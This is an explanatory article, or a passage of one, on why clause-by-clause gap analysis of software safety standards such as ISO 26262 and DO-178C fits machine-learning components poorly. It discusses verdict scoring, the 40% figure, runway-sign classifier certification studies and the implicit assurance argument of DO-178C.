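# Criticisms of Clause-by-Clause Gap Analysis for Machine Learning Safety

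## Software safety standards and learned components

A clause-by-clause gap analysis compares an existing safety standard with a technology that the standard's writers did not have in mind. For each requirement, the analyst records whether it applies to the technology and whether the technology can meet it. In machine learning safety, the standards are usually those for software in aircraft, cars and industrial equipment. Software whose behaviour comes from training on data fits these standards badly.

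### What the standards require

The most general of them is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. An introductory guide, *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), uses the term "safety function" for a function that a system must perform to keep a risk at an accepted level. One example is closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The developer gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and higher levels require more rigorous work. arc42's *IEC 61508* notes that many industries, including road vehicles and medical devices, have built their own standards on it. The second edition dates from 2010, and Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the third.

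ISO 26262, the adaptation for cars, addresses hazards that arise when safety-related electrical and electronic systems malfunction, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, such as a car following the vehicle ahead too closely. Early in a project, the developer lists the hazards and grades each one by the three criteria that Automotive IQ's *Car safety* describes: how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could still control it. The grade is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. Every requirement derived from a hazard inherits its grade. Part 6, on software, recommends methods for coding, design, verification and testing (83 by one count), many of them more strongly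 at higher ASILs.

The corresponding document in aviation is DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, trace its line back to 1982 and describe its purpose as guidance for producing airborne software that does its intended job with enough confidence in its safety. Its requirements, called objectives, state what the developer must achieve but mostly leave open how. Its integrity levels run in the opposite alphabetical direction from the automotive ones, from Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety and which has no objectives to meet. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) explain in *ML meets aerospace* that at Level D the developer may need to give assurance only for the high-level requirements, whereas from Level C up to Level A the objectives cover every level of requirement.

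Software safety standards use different terms in different industries, but the process they require is much the same. Developers write the requirements first, trace the design and code back to them, and derive tests from them. The integrity level determines how rigorous this work must be. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reduce the approach of ISO 26262 to the principle that enough rigour in development brings the remaining risk from software failure down to an acceptable level. On this principle, confidence in the software comes from how people built it, and nobody has to measure how often the finished software fails.

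### The V-model

Engineers draw this sequence as a letter V. They work down the left side from requirements through increasingly detailed design to the code at the bottom. They then work up the right side, testing the code against each stage of the design in turn. A speed limiter that limits a delivery van to 90 km/h is simple enough to illustrate every step.

| Stage | Left side: what the developer writes | Right side: how the developer tests it |
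|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement | The limiter shall stop the engine from driving the van above the set limit. | Drive the van on a test track with the pedal down and record its speed. |
| Software requirement | If the speed is above the limit, the limiter is on and the pedal is not on the floor, the software shall request zero torque. | Feed speed and pedal signals to the complete software and compare its torque requests with the rule. |
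| Architecture | One unit checks the speed signal, a second applies the rule, a third sends the torque request. | Join the units and check that each passes the right values to the next. |
| Unit design | The second unit takes a speed, a switch position and a pedal position, and returns "cut" or "do not cut". | Call the unit by itself with 89, 90 and 91 km/h. |

Traceability requires each entry on the left to follow from the one above it, and each line of code to follow from the unit design. Suppose a reviewer finds a line that switches the limiter off in reverse gear, which no requirement in the table accounts for. Either somebody forgot to write down a requirement, or the program does something nobody asked for. In both cases, tracing exposes the problem before the van is on the road.

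Developers derive tests from the requirements to check that the software does what it should, with both ordinary inputs and abnormal ones such as a missing speed signal. They then measure how much of the code those tests exercise, because code that no test reaches may hide unintended behaviour. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The limiter's rule has three conditions, so four tests are enough. In one test, all three conditions hold and the software cuts the torque. In each of the others, a different condition fails while the other two hold, and the software does not cut the torque.

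All of this depends on the sentence in the second row of the table. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe calls a requirement like this an actionable specification. Let ψ be a statement about the initial conditions and φ a statement about the required result. A system S is correct if, whenever ψ is true and S runs, S finishes in a state where φ is true. For the limiter, ψ could be "the van is above its limit, the limiter is on and the pedal is not on the floor", and φ "the torque request is zero". This rule defines the correct torque request for every speed above 90, including speeds that no tester will ever try, and any other request in those conditions is an error.

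### A component that learns from data

Suppose the same van must brake for pedestrians, and an engineer has to write a rule for recognizing them in a camera image. Salay and Czarnecki consider some possible rules. One is that a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is very likely a pedestrian. This rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is hidden behind something. It also relies on "leg" and "arm", which are no easier to define in terms of pixels than "pedestrian". A looser rule, that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, covers nearly all pedestrians but also many other objects, such as dustbins.

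The difficulty of specifying pedestrian detection comes more from the human category "pedestrian" than from the sensing. Salay and Czarnecki think engineers could specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precisely and program it with radar, laser sensors and signal processing. They regard "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" as impossible to specify completely.

Engineers therefore train a detector on images that people have labelled as containing pedestrians or not. They choose the training settings and a neural network, which is a layered arrangement of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start at some base value, and an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to bring the network's outputs closer to the labels. The engineers then measure the network's performance on images they kept out of the training. The trained detector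 is a learned component. In Goodloe's phrase, "the data is the algorithm," because the component's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written code.

The images serve in place of a specification, but not as well. The limiter's rule covers an unlimited number of cases, while a training set contains only the cases that somebody collected. Nothing guarantees that those cases represent the streets where the van will drive. Dangerous cases tend to be rare, so a set that reflects ordinary traffic may contain very few of them, and the streets can change after training. Salay and Czarnecki point out that training cannot also serve as verification, because it fits the model to the examples by design. A good fit doesn't show that the examples were the right ones.

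The detector's behaviour lies in its weights, which nobody wrote and which mean little to a human reader individually, so a reviewer has no line of code to trace to a requirement. According to Luettig and colleagues, aviation developers can still write high-level requirements and refine them into requirements on data and performance, with the data taking the place of the low-level requirements. A gap remains between these requirements and data and what the trained model does. Coverage measurements are also less informative for a neural network. A tester can pick images that activate every unit, but Goodloe considers that easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

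From the start, engineers expect a learned component to give some wrong answers, whereas they treat a wrong answer from programmed software as a bug. If the limiter fails to cut the torque at 91 km/h, a programmer can find the bug and remove it. Some bugs survive, but no requirement allows for them. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a model recognise an object with 98% probability. The requirement is satisfied if tests show that the model reaches 98% on the validation data. The safety engineer still has to show that the other 2% will not endanger anyone, including for inputs outside the validation data, where predicting a model's performance is an open research problem. Conditions can also drift away from those in the data, so a detector can get worse in service even though its developers made no mistake.

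All of this applies more to some uses of machine learning than to others. Engineers already knew how to build aircraft collision-avoidance systems by conventional means, so they can still say what a correct answer is when they use a neural network for that task. Goodloe uses one such system, ACAS Xu, to argue that established methods can extend to learned components that have an actionable specification. The pedestrian detector is one of the harder cases, where the only specification available is a large collection of examples.

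### What a gap analysis is for

A company seeking approval for aircraft software can use DO-178C but does not have to. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recognizes the standard as an acceptable means of showing compliance with the airworthiness rules and describes itself as one means among possible others. A company that takes this route should satisfy all the objectives for its software level, so a single objective that a learned component cannot meet is a serious problem even if the component meets all the rest. The company may instead propose its own method, but Luettig and colleagues warn that the authority is not certain to accept it.

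Writing a new standard is slow. The committee behind DO-178C received its mandate in December 2004 and finished in November 2011, and it was only updating the previous version. Everyone involved therefore has reason to find out which existing requirements still work for learned components. Regulators need to know what evidence they can still demand, industry committees need to know what a supplement or new standard must contain, and researchers look for problems that no existing technique adequately solves.

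A gap analysis takes each requirement of an existing standard and records a verdict on it, for example that it applies, applies if adapted, or does not apply. "Clause" here means one such requirement, whether the standard calls it a requirement, an objective or a recommended method. Salay and Czarnecki's analysis of Part 6 shows the usual steps. They restate a requirement, interpret it for software built with machine learning, and judge how far it applies. Where it falls short, they suggest an adaptation if they can find one. They also add requirements for matters the old standard does not cover, such as the quality of a data set. Their analysis covers individual learned components inside an otherwise conventional design, but not systems in which one network does everything from the camera to the steering.

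The aerospace industry's own gap analysis is AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, from the standards body SAE International. According to its rationale, the committee must first review the existing standards "to understand how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used", and then list the concerns that a future means of compliance has to address. This wording assumes that the existing standards fall short, and the purpose of the analysis is to find out where.

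Critics object to clause-by-clause gap analysis on three grounds. First, it uses a standard written for programmed software as the baseline for learned components, and that standard may be the wrong measure. Second, comparing clauses can miss hazards that arise from interactions among parts, people and surroundings, even when no single part has failed. Third, a list of verdicts encourages developers and assessors to tick off clauses instead of showing that the system is safe.

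## How a gap analysis reaches its verdicts

In a gap analysis, the analyst chooses a standard, makes some assumptions about the learned component, lists the clauses and gives each one a verdict. The analyst then adds up the verdicts, often as a percentage, and proposes new clauses where the existing ones fall short. Each step requires judgement, so analysts can reach different results about the same component.

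### From a standard to a list of verdicts

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, first searched all ten parts of the standard's 2011 first edition for areas that concern software components and where a learned component needs different treatment from a programmed one. They found such areas only in Part 3, where the developer analyses hazards, and Part 6, on software. The results therefore include no verdicts on clauses in the other eight parts.

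Salay and colleagues' main assumption was that developers would use learning only inside individual units, such as the van's pedestrian detector, and would connect the units with ordinary code. They had advised against end-to-end systems, in which one network does the whole job. This assumption determines many of the verdicts in advance. By their count, Part 6 specifies 75 techniques, 34 for units and 41 for the architecture that connects them. If the architecture is still ordinary code, the 41 techniques apply to it as usual, and only the 34 for units are in doubt.

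They sorted the 34 techniques into three categories. "Ok" means that a technique works without modification. Most of these are black-box techniques, in which the tester looks only at inputs and outputs, so how developers built the component doesn't matter. One example is testing at the edges of an input range, as with the speed limiter at 89, 90 and 91 km/h. Fault injection reaches inside the component but is also "Ok", because a tester can break a network's links or change its weights at random and watch what happens. "Adapt" means that a technique needs some change. A walk-through, in which people step through the code to look for mistakes, is in this category because nobody can read a neural network that way. "N/A" is for techniques that only make sense for code, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

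Salay and colleagues rated about 40% of the unit-level techniques "N/A". The share was about the same whether they counted every technique, only the recommended ones or only the highly recommended ones. A significant part of the list carried over unchanged, but most of the highly recommended techniques in that part belong to the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

The reason for the "N/A" verdicts matters as much as their number. Salay and colleagues found that Part 6 is biased towards languages such as C and Java, in which a program is a sequence of instructions. The same bias makes it hard to get approval for functional and logic programming, which are mature and do not involve learning. The 40% therefore partly measures how closely the standard's writers had one style of programming in mind. A network has no variable names to confuse, so the rule about them is of no use there. But the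 rule's purpose, to help people understand the implementation and find its bugs, is still as important, and Salay and colleagues proposed stating such clauses in terms of their intent.

In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki went through every requirement of Part 6 and discussed those that machine learning affects. One table in the standard lists ten coding-style principles for the design of units, including no recursion, no unconditional jumps and limited use of pointers. They judged the whole table not applicable. If the 2017 analysis did the same, this table accounts for ten of the roughly 14 techniques behind the 40%.

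Verdicts in the middle category are harder to interpret. Salay and Czarnecki describe the clause on verifying units as generally applicable but highly reliant on progress in interpretability, the ability to understand how a model reaches its outputs. Fault injection needs only a new way of causing the fault, but a walk-through of a large network requires solving an open research problem. An analyst can describe both as applicable with some adaptation, so a reader who sees only the verdicts cannot tell which adaptation is available today.

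A clause can be rated "applicable" and still be hard for a trained model to meet. One clause requires unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki read it to mean that every failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment, at every ASIL. In hardware a very low error rate would be acceptable, because nobody can eliminate random faults, but programmers can eliminate every software error on a known input. Trained models normally fail on some of their test images, so few pedestrian detectors would meet the clause comfortably, even though it makes sense to apply it to them.

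### Turning verdicts into a score

Salay and Czarnecki also worked out how much of the standard survives when a component lacks a specification or when people cannot interpret it. They calculated a score for each ASIL:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here a is the ASIL, and m runs over all methods of one type, either verification or testing. Verification methods check a design or its implementation by reading or analysing it, and testing methods run it. C(m) is 1 if method m can still be used under the stated condition and 0 otherwise. The weight R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. The score is the share of the total weight that belongs to usable methods.

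If three methods have weights 2, 2 and 1, and only the first and third apply, the score is (2 + 1) / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.60. The weights change with the ASIL. For instance, running redundant software in parallel carries no recommendation at ASIL A or B, a recommendation at C and a high recommendation at D. Salay and Czarnecki therefore calculated S(a) once for each of the four levels and averaged the results.

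| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, testing and verification each lose about half of their weight, since many methods compare the component with a statement of what it should do. Without interpretability, verification loses about three quarters of its weight, including manual walk-throughs and inspections, but testing loses little because a tester needs only the inputs and outputs. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that specifications matter for both activities and that interpretability is critical for verification. Researchers can use this result to see which missing property blocks which kind of evidence.

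Each row removes only one property, however, and a neural network that detects pedestrians lacks both. The table has no row for that case, but a method that works when both properties are missing must also work when only one is. The combined score can therefore be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing, and it could be much lower.

The scores barely differ between ASILs, with standard deviations of 0.03 or less. Salay and Czarnecki report this to show that the average represents all four levels. All four calculations use the same values of C(m), so the small differences are not evidence that the underlying judgements are right.

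A more basic problem is that the score depends on how the standard's writers divided up their text. In the example with weights 2, 2 and 1, suppose a committee splits the first clause into two clauses, each with weight 2, without changing the work required. The score rises to (2 + 2 + 1) / (2 + 2 + 2 + 1) = 5/7, or 0.71. If the committee instead splits the second clause, which does not apply, the score falls to 3/7, or 0.43. The component and its safety are the same in both cases. Weighting the methods doesn't solve this problem, because the committee chose the weights with programmed software in mind, and they don't show how much each method contributes to the safety of a network.

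### What the 40% figure counts

The two analyses of ISO 26262 show that the choice of what to count affects the total. The 2017 paper gives 75 techniques for Part 6, and the 2018 report gives 83 methods. The difference of eight matches the number of coding guidelines in the 2018 list, covering matters such as naming conventions, style guides and low complexity. Salay and Czarnecki call these guidelines generally not applicable to learned components, but they think three of them could help make a model more interpretable.

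The following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that "about 40%" of 34 techniques means 14, and it keeps those 14 verdicts fixed while changing what else is counted.

| What the analyst counts | Not applicable | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-level techniques only | 14 | 34 | 41% |
| Unit-level techniques and all eight coding guidelines, none of them applicable | 22 | 42 | 52% |
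| The same, with three guidelines counted as adaptable | 19 | 42 | 45% |
| All 75 techniques, with every architectural technique still applicable | 14 | 75 | 19% |

An analyst could defend any of these rows, but the percentage means little unless the reader knows which question the analyst was asking. The unit level is the right choice for finding out how much of the guidance for a single learned unit still works. Someone asking how much of Part 6 a manufacturer would have to replace should also include the architecture, and would get a figure less than half as large.

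Other researchers can easily overlook that question when they repeat the figure. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reviews about 300 papers on making learned components dependable. To show that conventional safety engineering fits machine learning badly, it says that an analysis by Salay and co-workers found that about 40% of "software safety methods" do not apply to machine learning models. It mentions neither the restriction to unit-level techniques nor the assumption that the rest of the software remains a conventional program, so a reader would naturally take the number to cover software safety methods in general. The 2017 paper makes this mistake easy because it introduces its charts as covering the unit level and then refers simply to "the techniques".

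### Writing new clauses

After judging the existing clauses, Salay and Czarnecki added 12 new ones. The first is a decision gate: before using a learned component for a safety requirement, the developer must assess whether a programmed one could meet it and, if so, use that instead. Sometimes a programmed component is sufficient if the requirement is made stricter. For example, a vehicle that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, so a programmed obstacle detector may be enough. It would not be enough if a collision were unavoidable and the vehicle had to identify which of two obstacles was a person.

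Other new clauses concern the model and its training. The developer must show that every feature the model uses has a causal connection with its output. Average image brightness might correlate with the presence of pedestrians in one data set, but it would still be an unacceptable basis for detecting them. Another clause, which also depends on interpretability, requires an analysis of why the component passed or failed each test, since a detector can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

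These clauses address real weaknesses of learned components, but the analysts had to draw them from their own knowledge of machine learning. The comparison with ISO 26262 shows where each old clause fails, but not what the standard's writers would have added if they had known about training data. The procedure also has no step for checking whether 12 new clauses are enough. Like the old clauses, the new ones require analyses, procedures and justified choices, and none of the new clauses sets a maximum error rate. Salay and Czarnecki leave that to the safety requirements and the ASIL of each component.

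### Clauses that a network meets too easily

The verdicts so far concern whether a clause applies and how much trouble it would cause. Some clauses apply to a neural network and cause no trouble, yet meeting them provides no evidence of safety, and the usual categories don't cover them.

Structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, is the clearest example. The speed limiter needed four well-chosen tests, but the code of a neural network contains few decisions. The network multiplies and adds numbers in much the same order whatever the image shows, and the differences in its behaviour come from the weights, which are data. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, points out that 100% coverage is too easy to reach for a network. The measurement cannot detect unintended behaviour, missing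 requirements or insufficient data, which are the problems an assessor would want it to find.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) makes the same point about DO-178C. It describes the standard's structural coverage objectives as achievable for a network but generally not representative, and cites an earlier experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered all the code. A developer could run a single photograph through a pedestrian detector, record full coverage and so comply with the wording of the objective.

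In the scoring formula, such a clause would have C(m) = 1, the same value as a test that had exposed a dangerous fault. A gap analysis based only on whether a component can meet each clause will therefore overstate how much of the standard still works. Salay and Czarnecki handle coverage better than their formula would suggest. They call the existing measures not directly applicable and propose looking for substitutes designed for networks, such as the share of units that the tests activate. Goodloe objects that tests can activate every unit without showing much, so a substitute can have the same weakness.

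"Not applicable" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that a clause has no purpose for a network, like the rule about variable names, or that the clause still has a purpose but nobody knows how to comply with it. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to trace individual weights to the functions they implement, so a network cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C. Losing traceability removes one of the main ways of discovering that software does something nobody asked for, but counting verdicts equates this with the harmless loss of the rule about variable names.

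### The lowest aircraft level

The method looks best when it produces a positive result that a developer can use. Dmitriev and colleagues went one by one through the objectives of DO-178C and its companion standards for Level D, the lowest aircraft level that carries any objectives. They concluded that a learned component can meet all the applicable ones by standard methods. SAE's analysis had identified gaps without going into specific objectives. Dmitriev and colleagues wanted to let developers use machine learning in low-criticality systems without waiting for new regulations.

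The conclusion rests on the assumption that engineers train the network before the aircraft enters service and never let it learn in operation. It also depends on their treating training as part of system design, so that the software team receives a finished model and uses it as the low-level requirements, the detailed description from which programmers write code. A supplement to DO-178C already allows engineers to use models this way. A trained network suits the role because it consists of simple arithmetic that programmers can translate directly into code.

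Level D sets no objectives for low-level requirements, so the traceability problem has no effect there once the model counts as low-level requirements. The developer writes the high-level requirements in ordinary language, reviews them as usual and tests the finished software against them.

The same weights would have failed the analysis under a different label. DO-178C has a category for data files, such as configuration tables, that influence a program's behaviour without changing its code. This fits a file of weights rather well. But Dmitriev and colleagues exclude the category from their workflow because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which they consider impossible for a large network.

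There is a reasonable defence of this apparent loophole. A failure of Level D software can have only minor effects on safety, and authorities already accept programmed software at this level based on tests against its requirements. Cofer likewise says Level D treats software as a black box, with very little about how it works inside and nothing about unintended functions. He agrees that low-criticality applications are a sensible place to start, but suggests that assessors may need more than the existing objectives provide, including a description of the training data, the verification data and the operational design domain (the stated conditions in which the system is designed to work).

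Luettig and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that current aerospace standards are not directly applicable to machine learning. But their analysis was not limited to Level D. Their example, a system that identifies electrical devices plugged into an aircraft's computers, includes emergency lighting at Level A. The two conclusions are therefore compatible, and a verdict on "DO-178C and machine learning" can't be assessed unless it specifies the integrity level.

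### Runway signs at Level D and Level C

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a network to try out the Level D analysis. The network finds airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. They imagined three systems that could use it, and the verdicts differ between systems even though the network is the same. The first system reads signs aloud to the pilot, who can still see them, and belongs at Level D. The second can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign and belongs at Level C. The third steers an aircraft without a pilot and needs Level B or A.

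The study developed the network for the first system using 500 images from a flight simulator for training and testing and about 50 real frames from cockpit videos. The network had to detect signs with an average precision above 95%, and it exceeded 99% on the combined test images. The study then gave a verdict on each of 11 development and verification objectives. Three, such as loading the software onto the target computer, were out of scope because conventional methods cover them. Two others concern the agreement between high-level requirements and system requirements. One set of written requirements served as both, so the study counts these objectives as implicitly satisfied, which the supplement on models permits. The useful work in this area was an additional review, in which colleagues checked the training images against the written requirements.

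The tests also show how an objective can be met with little evidence. Even if the network had made no mistakes on 50 real images, and each image was an independent trial, a true error rate of nearly 6% would still be possible at 95% confidence, because 0.942 to the 50th power is about 0.05. Fifty real images therefore cannot establish a precision of 95%, and none of the 11 objectives sets a number. Dmitriev and colleagues present the real images as a demonstration of the concept. They say there is no prescribed ratio of real to simulated test data in current practice, and they plan to study the question.

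*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023), the later study, is more ambitious because it targets Level C, which does set objectives for low-level requirements. The team added a second network with a different structure, written in a different programming language by a different person and trained on images from a different simulator. A monitor compares the two outputs and marks the result as invalid if the networks classify the sign differently or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little. According to Dmitriev and colleagues, this lets developers build each network to Level D while the whole system reaches Level C.

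The study covers 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D. According to its summary, the team met 14 directly, covered four by testing the model instead of the final code, and justified five by the use of two networks and a monitor. The study's table, however, lists only four as justified by this architecture and the fifth, on how data and control pass between parts of the code, as outside the scope of the work. The discrepancy does not affect the argument, but anyone who quotes the summary will repeat a count that the table doesn't support.

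The four objectives justified by the architecture concern derived low-level requirements, traceability, test coverage of the low-level requirements and code coverage. These are the objectives that a network either cannot meet or can meet only trivially. The team could easily have recorded 100% code coverage but chose not to because they considered such measurements unrepresentative. This shows that careful analysts can avoid counting a trivially met objective as satisfied, even though their list of verdicts has no category for such cases.

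The case for Level C therefore depends on two different networks rarely making the same mistake at the same moment. To set the monitor, the team measured how far the networks' boxes overlapped on test images, dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. They set the minimum at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of equal size, offset by half their width, score 0.33 and would pass. Because overlap measures only agreement, the monitor can't detect a mistake that both networks make. Using different data, programmers and designs should make shared mistakes less likely, but both networks learned from simulated images, so anything that simulators generally draw badly could mislead both. The size of this risk can't be determined from the verdict on any individual objective.

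Dmitriev and colleagues also successfully adapt traceability, which normally connects requirements with code, to cover data instead. They tag each image with the conditions it shows, so a reviewer can see that one data set contains 228 images of fair weather but only 48 of snow. Both numbers comply, because the data only has to include snow, but the reviewer can now question the imbalance. Interest in this line of work continues, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, cites both the original Level D analysis and the Level C study.

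Dmitriev and colleagues also ran the comparison in the other direction, looking for a counterpart to each DO-178C objective in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning. Several objectives had none, including those requiring that test procedures be correct and that a design conform to the developer's own standards. The team marked both as possible gaps in the new guidance.

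## Whether the existing standard deserves to be the baseline

The runway-sign team marked two DO-178C objectives as possible gaps in EASA's guidance. The objective on test procedures has an obvious purpose, since faulty software can pass a badly written test. Leaving out the objective on design standards might remove a real protection or only some paperwork, and comparing the two texts can't tell us which.

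Any gap found in a gap analysis matters only if the clause contributed to safety. If it did, anyone writing a replacement needs to know how, so that the replacement can do the same job by other means. Software safety standards seldom include that information. The case against using them as the baseline therefore depends on how much anyone can find out about whether and how their clauses contribute to safety.

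### The argument implicit in DO-178C

In 2012, NASA and the FAA began a project to find out what argument DO-178C relies on and express it as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Each step in an assurance case needs a warrant, the reason the evidence supports the conclusion. DO-178C lists objectives and the records that show compliance with them, but it doesn't explain how they establish safety. When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument, they kept to the standard's wording, speculated as little as possible and put off judging the argument until they had written it all down.

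They started with Level D and worked up to Level A. At Level D, the main argument's conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It has two premises: the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, and the finished code satisfies the high-level requirements. A separate confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence. For the van's speed limiter, the main argument would cover whether the software requests zero torque at 91 km/h, and the confidence argument would cover whether the engineers tested the same version that is in the van.

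Level C adds objectives for low-level requirements. Holloway and Graydon first put these in the main argument, then moved them to the confidence argument, a choice several DO-178C experts supported. Level B adds a few more objectives and requires independent checks of some existing ones. Everything Level A adds to Level B concerns confidence.

Early in the project, Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* (2013) sorted the objectives by the part each would probably play. Those under "context" only set the conditions for the argument, such as the developer's agreement with the authority on a plan.

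| Level | Main argument | Confidence argument | Context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8 | 10 | 8 | 26 |
| C | 18 | 31 | 14 | 63 |
| B | 20 | 35 | 14 | 69 |
| A | 21 | 36 | 14 | 71 |

This sorting was provisional, but it shows that about half of the objectives at the upper three levels exist to justify confidence. A gap analysis usually gives every objective the same kind of verdict. Yet software is wrong if its code does not comply with its high-level requirements, while software whose tests miss some statements may still be right, though there is less reason to believe it is. In the finished reconstruction, the four Level C objectives that the runway-sign team justified by adding a second network all belong to the confidence argument. The second network must therefore give a reason to trust the first, which is a more useful description of the gap than "does not apply".

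When Holloway and Graydon assessed the argument, they noticed that its conclusion is about safety while its premises are only about correctness. A separate safety process, outside DO-178C, has to connect the two by making sure that the requirements contain everything needed for safety. Otherwise, following DO-178C may produce software that correctly implements bad requirements. Nobody can write the complete requirement for a pedestrian detector, so the argument is already weak before an analyst considers any individual objective. A clause-by-clause analysis doesn't show this problem because the connection between correctness and safety isn't one of the clauses.

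A similar problem affects the records that developers submit as evidence. DO-178C expects these records to be complete, but Holloway and Graydon found no objective that directly requires anyone to show that the requirements are complete. Completeness is one of the main worries when training images replace a specification. A clause-by-clause comparison will show no gap here because the standard has no clause for the network to fail.

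The warrants were the hardest part to find. At Level D, three objectives are supposed to establish that the high-level requirements are satisfactory. The high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, and be traceable. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explain why these three objectives are enough. Holloway and Graydon could write only that showing these properties is sufficient for Level D, and they had to use the same kind of empty warrant repeatedly.

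Their rule against speculation is part of the cause, since an analyst willing to speculate could have proposed reasons. But they had grounds for the rule. When the DO-178C committee tried to write a comprehensive rationale, its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary. They agreed much less about why, and less still about why an objective applied at one level and not another. This is a problem for Salay and colleagues' proposal to restate clauses in terms of their intent, because if the experts who maintain a clause disagree about its intent, an analyst's version is one opinion among several.

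A clause may have a reason that the standard doesn't state. Holloway noted in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (2012) that the official rationale covers only matters specific to aircraft certification and refers readers to the public literature for ordinary software engineering practice, so the justification for a routine clause may be in a textbook.

### Structural coverage and its warrant

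Structural coverage is a good example to work through because it is one of the few objectives with official reasons. At Level C, the tests together must execute every statement in the program. At Level B, every decision must also take each of its possible outcomes. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which took four tests for the speed limiter. Developers test the software against its requirements and then use coverage to judge how thorough those tests were. Holloway stresses that coverage is not itself a form of testing. It also helps to show that the software has no unintended functions.

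The likely justification for code is that a programmer who adds a function has to write statements for it. If no requirement mentions the function, tests derived from the requirements may never execute those statements, and a reviewer can then see which ones to examine. For example, a line might switch off the speed limiter in reverse gear. If no requirement mentions reverse gear, no test selects it, and the coverage report lists the line as never executed. This reasoning has limits even for code, because tests can execute a line without revealing its unwanted effect.

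The reasons for the exact thresholds are weaker. According to Holloway, the official rationale calls statement coverage satisfactory for Level C and decision coverage sufficient for Level B, with little further explanation. It describes MC/DC as a compromise, because the committee wanted developers to explore all the logic in Level A software but considered this impractical. The committee instead adopted an approach from hardware testing that three aircraft programmes had tried on software. The general purpose of the clause is clear, but an analyst cannot calculate how much coverage a different technology would need.

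The first step of the warrant does not hold for a trained network. Suppose that many people carrying umbrellas are mislabelled in the training images, and the pedestrian detector learns to ignore people with umbrellas. This behaviour is in the weights, not in a statement that someone wrote, so tests can execute every line of code without coverage analysis revealing the fault. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore say that developers need additional activities to detect unintended functions in a network.

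*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) makes the related argument that MC/DC is either trivial or intractable for a network. The result depends on the function each unit applies to its input. The tanh function is a smooth curve, so it involves no decision. The ReLU function passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero, which amounts to a decision in every unit. Even then, a programmer can write one "if" statement and apply it to all the units in a loop, so the code contains a single decision. The measurement then depends on how the programmer wrote the code, even though the detector behaves the same way.

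Analysts who start from the wording of the clause tend to look for something in the network that resembles a decision. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes test criteria inspired by MC/DC. Such criteria require tests to show, for example, that units in one layer independently affect a unit in the next. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) evaluates several such measures and argues that their similarity to established software metrics makes them more likely to be adopted in certification procedures. That may be a good prediction, but similarity to the old measure is no evidence that the new one detects unintended functions.

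There is reason to doubt that the existing standard deserves to be the baseline. A condition in a program describes a situation, such as the pedal being on the floor, so testing the condition also tests the situation. But nobody can give an individual unit in a neural network a meaning in advance, and researchers can only investigate afterwards what it responds to. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* therefore measures how well the training and test data cover the different kinds of input, which is closer to the purpose of the original clause. Checking that the data include people with umbrellas at night could expose the fault that code coverage missed.

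A list of known situations includes umbrellas only if somebody thinks of them. With ordinary code, coverage can expose a function that nobody had thought of, and such a list can't fully replace that. An analyst who knows the reason for requiring coverage can see what the list restores and what is still missing.

### Evidence that the standards work

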